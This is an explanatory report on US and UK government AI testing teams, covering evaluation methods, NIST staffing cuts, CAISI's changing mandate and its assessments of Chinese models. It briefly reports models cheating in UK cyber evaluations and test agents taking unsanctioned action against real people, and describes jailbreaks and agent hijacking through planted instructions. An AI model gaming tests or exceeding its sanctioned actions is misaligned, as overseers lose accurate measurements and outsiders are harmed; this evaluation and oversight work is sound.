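# How government AI testing teams fare when administrations change

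## What government AI testers do and what can be lost

In 2023 the United States and Britain each set up a small team of government scientists to test the most capable AI models, such as those developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both teams were first called the AI Safety Institute. The British team (the UK institute) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American team (the US institute) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

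Neither team can stop a company from releasing a model. They test what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, then report their findings to people who may or may not act on them. A new government can therefore easily damage a team without closing it, either by losing its scientists or by withholding its findings.

### One test from start to finish

The institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. This test is a good one to follow because the testers published both a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report. Anthropic also acknowledged the test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

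Testers need access to the model, and before release they have it only when, and for as long as, the developer allows. The public version of a chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it to break into a server may learn only that it refuses. Developers therefore often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI (2026) explained in a post about outside cyber tests that lowered safeguards let testers measure the underlying capability.

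US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then abbreviated their names, described the routine in the technical report. Staff first ran rough versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for mistakes in their own setup that held the model back. They fixed the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, and wrote up what they found. These checks matter because a badly built test makes a model look weaker than it is. When the same teams tested OpenAI's o1 a few weeks later, the early version they received repeatedly had trouble with tool use and output formatting. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in the o1 report that staff had to adapt their software and run the whole set again.

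Many of the tasks treat the model as an agent, working through a series of steps with software tools. At each step, the testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action. The program turns the action into a command, runs it inside a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the output to the record. It repeats the process until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. The tools are mostly ordinary ones (a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor). For hacking tasks, the model also has Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

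The Sonnet test covered four areas, including biology, software development and safeguards. In biology, the US institute used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model mostly fell well short of human experts, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once it had bioinformatics tools. In software development, the US institute asked the model to improve other machine-learning models. On average, it achieved 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model. Both institutes also tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and both usually got past them.

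The cyber results need careful interpretation. The new model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. By the institutes' method, the standard error on a set that size is about seven percentage points, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, and found the new model ahead at "apprentice" level, 36% to 29%. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the 40 public challenges when it had ten attempts at each, but 35% on an average single attempt.

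Government testers also check AI models for chemical risks, although this exercise did not cover chemistry. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists chemical weapons, along with cybersecurity and biosecurity, among the risks that CAISI tests for, and the UK institute described chemical tests as early as May 2024.

The testers then report their findings. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, while the company could still make changes. The testing also gives officials their own view of a model. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic they were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland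 Security helped with the biology. Specialists from across government also regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the US institute convenes.

The public receives test results last and in the least detail. The UK institute withheld its biology findings on both models, and the institutes warned that nobody should take the results they did publish as a sign that a model is safe to release. Still, publication lets outsiders spot discrepancies. NIST's summary of the o1 test gives the model's score on the UK apprentice-level challenges as 36%, while the technical report gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model.

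### Six parts that fail separately

To run such a test, a government needs skilled staff, access to models, a mandate, money, freedom to report, and tools with the computing power to run them. It can lose any one of these and keep the other five, at least for a while.

The most obvious thing a testing team can lose is its staff. A round of dismissals aimed at recent hires would empty a new team in a week, leaving nobody to use its agreements and test software.

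Access depends on the developer's goodwill unless the company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it. CAISI did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on graphics processors in the cloud. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them not public, put it level with one about eight months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. So a testing body that lost the cooperation of every American developer could still do useful work on open models, but it could not test unreleased closed ones, where early warning is most valuable.

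Britain's AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, to the public in April 2024, and the US institute used it in the o1 test, so that tool would outlive either body. Private test tasks would be lost unless someone passed them on. Both the framework and the tasks also go out of date. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and by October it was changing the security of its test environment. A team that kept its people and its access but stopped rebuilding its tools would probably soon produce misleading numbers.

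A mandate is the job that someone with authority has given the team, and it can gradually shift to another office without anyone on the team being laid off. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes something close to this. CAISI went on testing, but it had only a marginal role in the administration's decisions to restrict two Anthropic models and delay one of OpenAI's, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it.

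An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer puts the ratio nearer one to six. A shortage of money reduces the number of models a team can test, and may well lead it to report that models are weaker than they are. The UK institute found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes the agent's measured capability, and both institutes had already warned in 2024 that their modest spending might lead them to understate what models could do.

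A government testing team can suddenly lose its freedom to publish. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while its internal testing continued, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The UK institute has also withheld findings on biology, but its own testers decided what was too dangerous to publish. A partner abroad can still make some of a restricted team's work public. In late July the UK institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of another model, Kimi K3.

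### What it means to survive

An institute can therefore survive in three senses. The organisation survives if it is still part of the government, with a head and a budget. Its expertise survives if the people who know how to do the work are still doing it somewhere, with usable tools. Its independence survives if testers can choose what to test and report the results regardless of who dislikes them.

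The evidence suggests that CAISI was intact as an organisation in late 2026, but that its expertise was somewhat thinner after several departures and its independence was in real doubt. In July, Transformer judged that the institute was not under threat and had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that the administration had sidelined it. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. No one in that story cited an altered finding, so harm to the content of the tests is unconfirmed, though the halt in publication is established.

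In principle, expertise could also survive the loss of the organisation. If a government abolished a testing body, its members could move together to a university or company and continue working with the same public software, though they would have to secure access to models again.

### Ways to obtain the work

This is why it matters who employs the testers. Both institutes are in-house teams, meaning the testers work for the government. The alternatives are easiest to define using American law, where the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 separates three of them by purpose.

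Under a contract, the government buys a defined service for its own use, such as a set of biological test questions delivered by a certain date. Under a grant, it gives money to an outside organization for a public purpose, and the recipient largely directs the work. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency's staff expect to take a substantial part in the project.

Another arrangement is the federally funded laboratory, such as Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government pays for the laboratory and often owns the site, while a university, a non-profit or a company runs it under a long-term agreement and employs the scientists. This is somewhere between an in-house team and a contract, because the staff are outside the civil service but work year after year for the same public sponsor.

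None of these arrangements supplies all six parts. A grant brings money and usually considerable freedom to publish, but it doesn't oblige any developer to hand over an unreleased model. A contractor may have excellent tools but no say over what happens to the results. In-house testers can most easily work with secret material (CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings), but a new minister or president can also instruct them most directly. Governments can end grants and contracts too, under separate rules.

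Testing bodies sign some agreements that don't involve buying anything. According to NIST's site, CAISI has a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, about evaluating AI systems at the point of purchase. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together. The US institute's access to models began with two such memorandums.

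### The US institute before January 2025

The Biden administration created the US institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI, and announced it at Britain's AI safety summit late that year. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies, and a successor can cancel it with a signature. Congress passed no law to establish the institute. Some members have since drafted bills to do so, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The institute was, however, part of NIST, an agency that had done measurement work for more than 120 years and had roughly 3,400 employees by early 2025.

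In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and let experts move between them. On 29 August the US institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the first of their kind. Each set out a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The parties would also do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

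The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Either the companies or the government could withdraw. The memoranda also covered only two developers. Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to help with the institute's guidelines and standards, a much smaller commitment than handing over an unreleased model, and Elon Musk's xAI had not done even that. Still, within four months of signing, the institute had tested and reported on a new model from each of its two partners.

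It did this as a very new team. NIST gave no headcount or budget when it announced the agreements, but Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the staff were still on probation in February 2025. Probation is the first stretch of a federal job, typically a year, when dismissal is easiest, so most of them had probably joined during 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, announced early that February that she was leaving, and claimed that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. She was judging her own team, but Transformer's assessment 17 months later was similar. President Trump had already rescinded the Biden order by then. The institute still existed, but it had no permanent director and no statutory basis.

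## The threatened layoffs at NIST in early 2025

Two weeks after Kelly announced that she was leaving, reporters heard that NIST was about to dismiss its recent hires, including most of the AI Safety Institute's staff. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer people, and apparently none of the institute's scientists.

### From the repeal to the reports of mass firings

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th of 78 items listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also covered diversity programmes, offshore drilling and sanctions, and did not mention the institute. Trump gave two of his policy advisers 45 days to recommend further repeals. On 23 January, in another White House order, he told officials to find anything agencies had done under the Biden order that conflicted with his own AI policy, and to suspend,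 revise or rescind it where the law allowed.

The Conference Board, a business research group, explained in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the repeal did not close the institute because the Biden administration had set it up separately from the order, on its own legal foundation. The group thought it was unclear whether the institute would continue.

Trump had also frozen federal hiring. On 28 January, in an email titled "A Fork in the Road", the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered to keep paying federal workers until 30 September if they agreed to resign. Some agencies repeated the offer in April. Roughly 154,000 people, or 7% of the federal workforce, left this way, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026).

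NIST had no permanent director during this period. Laurie Locascio had left the post at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body, as Meyer noted. Elizabeth Kelly left the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 5 February, after a year as its first director. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), she wrote that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright". According to Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, she had helped write Biden's AI order while advising him on economic policy, so she was closer to the old administration than a typical scientist on her staff was. The following week, the administration left the institute's staff out of the international AI summit in Paris.

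On 19 February, Axios reported plans to fire 497 people at NIST, about one in seven of its employees. Those to be fired included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios described the institute as "gutted" by the cuts.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. Its sources agreed on a figure of up to roughly 500 firings and said that some employees had already received verbal notice, but some said that officials had not settled the scope. The article reported that the institute "could also face cuts". Neither outlet said how many institute staff were on the list.

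Outside commentators mostly relied on the more alarming account of the layoffs. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) urged the administration to exempt NIST's AI experts. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) compared the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. That comparison was wrong because the figure covered all 497 of NIST's probationary employees, many of whom worked on semiconductor subsidies.

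### What NIST did on 3 March

On Monday 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number reported in February. According to Axios, 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same two figures, citing its own sources, but described the 42 as people hired under the CHIPS Act.

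If Axios was right about technical staff, the scientists who ran the institute's tests kept their jobs. Neither outlet said where the other 31 people worked, so the institute may still have lost an administrator or a policy adviser.

Officials almost certainly spared the technical staff on purpose. Postdoctoral researchers alone made up 15% of the 497, so a random selection of 73 would have included about eleven of them. The officials' reason is less clear. A federal court in California had just ruled that OPM could not order certain agencies to fire employees, and OPM had changed its guidance to say it was not requiring any firings. This gave departments more room to choose, but the ruling concerned other agencies and does not explain who stayed at NIST. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may have influenced the decision. He had told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST's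 scientists "understand AI technology" and that he was excited to oversee them.

In mid-March a judge in Maryland ordered several agencies, including NIST, to offer dismissed probationary employees their jobs back. The order was temporary, and the White House appealed. AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) reported that some agencies seemed to be putting rehired employees on paid leave instead of returning them to work. Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026) reported that a court eventually ruled the mass firings of probationary staff illegal but did not require reinstatement for many of those fired. Some of those who did get their jobs back did not return to work until December.

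### Why a new team is easy to dismiss

Probation gives managers time to see how new civil servants work before committing to keep them. It lasts a year in the competitive service, the part of the civil service with standard hiring rules. Staff in the excepted service, which has separate hiring rules, serve a trial period instead. According to PolicyRisk's *New Rule Makes Federal Probation a Real Make-or-Break Period*, the trial period lasts one year for people with hiring preference, mostly veterans, and two years for everyone else. First-time managers also serve a probationary period, even if they have been in government for years.

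Dismissal becomes much harder after that. Under Title 5 of the US Code, an agency removing a tenured employee must usually give 30 days' written notice with its reasons and consider the employee's reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal outside the agency. To cut posts rather than particular people, the agency must carry out a reduction in force, a formal layoff whose rules about who goes first also favor employees with tenure and long service.

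Employees on probation have few of these protections. Until April 2025, an agency could fire them only for their performance or conduct, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on "Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service"*. But they had little opportunity to contest the agency's judgement.

The institute was set up in late 2023, and Kelly became its director in early 2024. When the February reports appeared, anyone who had joined the government to work for her had served about a year at most, and many had served less, so anyone on a two-year trial period was still in it. Only people who had moved from other government jobs were likely to have tenure, and according to the Center for AI Policy, most of the relevant experts had recently come from the private sector. A cut aimed at recent hires will therefore hit a new team hardest, even if nobody in the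 government has anything against that team. Most of the 2024 recruits would normally have had tenure by 2026 if they had stayed.

Before 24 April 2025, federal employees on probation gained tenure automatically unless their agency acted to remove them. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14284* (2025), which Trump signed that day, they lose their jobs when probation ends unless the agency head, or someone acting for the head, certifies in the last 30 days that keeping them would benefit the federal service. In guidance to agencies, OPM (2025) applied the requirement to anyone whose probation ended on or after 23 July 2025. Someone who joined NIST in August 2024 on a one-year term would have needed this certification.

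The administration had a reasonable case for the change. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had found that agencies often failed to screen out unsuitable people during probation, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Probationary Periods to Improve the Federal Service* (2025) noted. The Biden administration had itself recommended that agencies alert supervisors before probation ended, according to FEDweek's *OPM Finalizes Management-Friendly Rules on Probationary Employees*. The new default carries an added risk for a testing team, though, because a scientist whose results annoy someone senior can now lose the job if that person does nothing.

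OPM also made dismissals harder to challenge. Since 2 September 2026, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026) has required probationary employees to appeal to OPM instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board. A court had earlier found that OPM lacked the authority to order the 2025 firings of probationary employees. An accompanying OPM FAQ to the 2026 rule limits appeals to four groups of employees. In December 2025, OPM (2025) had proposed giving probationary employees no right to a hearing.

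Tenured staff have also lost some protection. In the same round of changes, OPM took over appeals against formal layoffs (OPM, 2026). It had already finalised a rule in February 2026, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (OPM, 2026), which created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career posts that influence policy. OPM did this because supervisors reported great difficulty in removing employees. Someone who only runs tests probably falls outside the category, but a colleague who advises officials on what the results mean might not.

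### Departures after the firings

The March firings accounted for only a small part of NIST's losses in 2025. More than 700 people left that year and the agency shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce. Zhang, who took these figures from OPM data, found that only about 80 of those who left NIST had accepted the deferred resignation offer. NIST completed no formal layoffs, so most of the rest must have resigned, retired or reached the end of their appointments. The hiring freeze meant that NIST could replace very few of them. Across the science agencies Zhang examined, new employees made up no more than 2% of staff.

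These figures cover the whole of NIST. No published count shows how many people resigned from the institute, took the buyout or lost their jobs in later cuts. The closest comparison is NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works with the institute but is separate from it. Its director, Kevin Stine, said in early 2026 that the laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left, which suggests it shrank by nearly a quarter in a year.

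That laboratory also checks the encryption in products the government buys. David Hawes, who manages the checks, said junior staff had typically done the document reviews and that his team had reduced its backlog "in spite of the loss" of people, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The institute may have had a similar experience, or it may have done better. Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and kept it as industry's main contact for testing. A year later, Transformer still rated its technical staff among the best in Washington, which could be true whether the institute kept its 2024 recruits or lost many of them and hired good replacements.

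### Do civil servants leave when the president changes?

Most American civil servants do not leave because of an election. The most detailed evidence comes from *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, a working paper by Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016, revised 2019). They used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees, the military departments and sensitive agencies. They estimated each employee's chance of leaving in each year, controlling for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

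Bolton and colleagues found a clear rise in departures only among senior executives, the roughly 7,000 career managers just below the political appointees. About 7.7% of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. Among professionals in grades 13 to 15, the level below, slightly fewer people left than usual. The drop is 0.4 percentage points in the paper's text but 0.1 in its table. The researchers suggest these professionals stay to compete for the jobs their bosses have just vacated.

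Bolton and colleagues used expert surveys to class agencies as liberal, conservative or neither. They found higher turnover in liberal agencies under Republican presidents and in conservative agencies under Democrats, with the largest effect in the first three years. People were also less likely to leave agencies whose work the president discussed in the State of the Union address. When all these factors were combined, the chance that a senior executive would leave within three years rose from 19.75% in the most favourable case to 25.85% in the least. The paper's headline figure of a 30.9% increase is the relative change, which amounts to about six percentage points.

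Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found even less. They matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and saw large partisan swings among political appointees but no political cycle in the civil service. The two studies roughly agree about ordinary staff and differ mainly over a small group at the top.

Kelly's departure looks like what Bolton and colleagues would predict for a senior official with close ties to the previous president's policy, although she may have been too political a figure to be included in their data. Directors can also leave without a change of president. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, who took over in April 2026, resigned after three months.

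The research is a poor guide for the institute's scientists. Neither study covers a year like 2025. NIST would have lost about 210 of its roughly 3,400 people at the older data's average rate for all employees, 6.2% a year, but it lost more than 700. Bolton and colleagues also grouped people by rank and didn't report separate results for new recruits, who were most at risk of being laid off in February 2025.

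Some of their findings are relevant to a team like this one, but they point in opposite directions. Trump wanted American dominance in AI, and people tend to stay in agencies that work on a president's priorities. But the institute's original purpose was to reduce the risks of AI, which was Biden's priority and not Trump's. Outside job offers probably matter more than either. Federal employees are generally more likely to leave when local unemployment is low, and private AI laboratories pay much higher wages than the government. Bolton and colleagues think many civil servants put up with a president they dislike because changing jobs is hard, but it is much easier for a machine-learning researcher with an offer from a developer.

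A small team can also suffer badly from a change too small for these studies to detect. At the normal exit rate for grades 13 to 15, 4.4% a year, a hypothetical team of 30 would lose one or two people a year. One more resignation would nearly double the team's losses, and if only that person could build its biology tests, the team might have to stop testing for biological risks until it found a replacement.

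## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US institute seems to have kept its scientists in March 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to regulate, so it isn't clear which standards he meant. The six tasks he gave CAISI were much closer to the institute's existing work than his complaint suggests.

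### The six tasks and the earlier mandate

They are best compared with the strategic vision that Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, released in May 2024. The institute's goals then included advancing the science of AI safety and working out, demonstrating and spreading safe practices, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Raimondo and the Department of Commerce also announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes as a summit was opening in Seoul.

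The first task Lutnick gave CAISI was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The AI Safety Institute had also drafted guidance for developers, but that guidance was about safety.

The second task was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. This continued the institute's core work, which had included testing models for cyber and biological risks in 2024. Lutnick added chemical weapons, which the published 2024 tests had not covered. He also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". An official could use that phrase to rule out work on dangers that nobody has yet observed, or could read it as simply describing what a measurement agency does.

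The third and fourth tasks were largely new. CAISI had to compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries", track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. It also had to look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. The 2024 tests had assessed how dangerous a new American model might be, and CAISI now also had to assess how far ahead America was.

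The fifth task was to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This continued an existing practice, as National Security Agency specialists had already helped judge o1's hacking attempts.

The sixth changed the institute's role abroad. CAISI would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and work for American dominance of international AI standards. That makes the institute partly an advocate for the industry it tests. The network Raimondo planned still exists, but NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

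Lutnick's statement dropped the goal of a science of AI safety and used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It also left out the aim of spreading safe practices, although the work on security guidelines partly overlaps with that aim.

### What the Action Plan added

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, gave CAISI more tasks. The most political was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the plan told CAISI to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves officials room to withhold them. Steptoe thought the findings could prompt other agencies to regulate.

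CAISI's other tasks built on the AI Safety Institute's work. It would work with American developers to evaluate national-security risks from their newest models, and assess the risks of foreign AI in American infrastructure. The plan also directed NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, only months after the administration had drawn up a list of almost 500 NIST employees to dismiss.

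Some of the new work had little to do with testing models. CAISI was to help other agencies evaluate AI for themselves, hold regular meetings on evaluation and develop standards for high-security data centres. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was also to work with industry so that teams responding to cyberattacks have standards and tools that account for AI.

According to the encyclopaedia article *AI Action Plan*, the plan also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. So NIST was to stop listing misinformation as a risk of AI in general while CAISI measured misleading political claims in Chinese models.

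CAISI made progress on at least some of these jobs. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that by May 2026 CAISI had started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for public comment on how to run automated benchmark tests. NIST also published a review of the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, based on workshops with practitioners and a survey of the research.

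### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major comparison under the new mandate on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the team used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

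The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, but the gap varied widely by subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Opus 4 led V3.1 by just over one point.

CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

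CAISI also carried out the political tests. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI also concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. One American model did similar work for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's main model. iHLS noted that CAISI had matched the models by performance rather than size, which is sensible for a buyer who cares about results.

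Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare, because the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. He presented his conclusions about NIST's motives as opinion.

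Hartford's objection to the framing is a good one, especially since backdoors were on Lutnick's list of things to look for, but it does much less to undermine the measurements. A company that lets an easily hijacked agent read its email has a security problem even if the model's developer meant no harm.

CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That summary was slightly harsh, since Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics sets. On the political questions, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have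 missed most of the censorship.

### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

To get from test scores to its May 2026 estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, a method for marking exams in which some questions are harder than others. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

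pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI's scoring method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI estimated these numbers from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, converted the abilities to a points scale and compared V4 with American models by release date. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On that scale, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

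A single ability score hides a lot in this case, as some of NIST's results show:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
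| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics sets but far lower in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. CAISI weighted those three areas, natural science and software engineering equally. V4's lag would be much smaller if mathematics counted for most of the result, and might be larger if cybersecurity counted for more. The cybersecurity score is also less certain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

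A government team might choose tests on which the foreign model does badly. CAISI addressed this concern in the evaluation, writing that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The tasks in PortBench and the ARC puzzles were not public, so V4 is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built and had not yet described in detail.

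CAISI's contrast between two months and eight made its disagreement with DeepSeek look larger than it was. DeepSeek conceded a gap of roughly three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also cited estimates of about seven months for China as a whole. CAISI's eight months is high but not out of line with these figures.

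The cost results are good evidence that CAISI was not just looking for ways to criticise Chinese models. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It listed this result among its main findings, even though the result weakened the September claim that DeepSeek cost more.

### GLM-5.2 and the joint test with Britain

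CAISI's most detailed report of 2026 covered GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, but it includes a stock market value from 17 July, so this version came out on 17 July or later. Both dates are after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and in cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, then about four months old. Two months earlier, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) had summarised CAISI's V4 results as showing that open models were falling further behind. GLM-5.2 is only one model, but it doesn't fit that trend well.

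The report also suggested that not all Chinese models are as easy to hijack as they had earlier appeared. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. That comparison favours the American models, because CAISI tested them with their companies' extra filters on and tested GLM-5.2 without any. CAISI did this because people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers would have no such filters.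 The comparison is therefore reasonable for judging real-world risk, but less useful for judging how well Z.ai trained the model to refuse.

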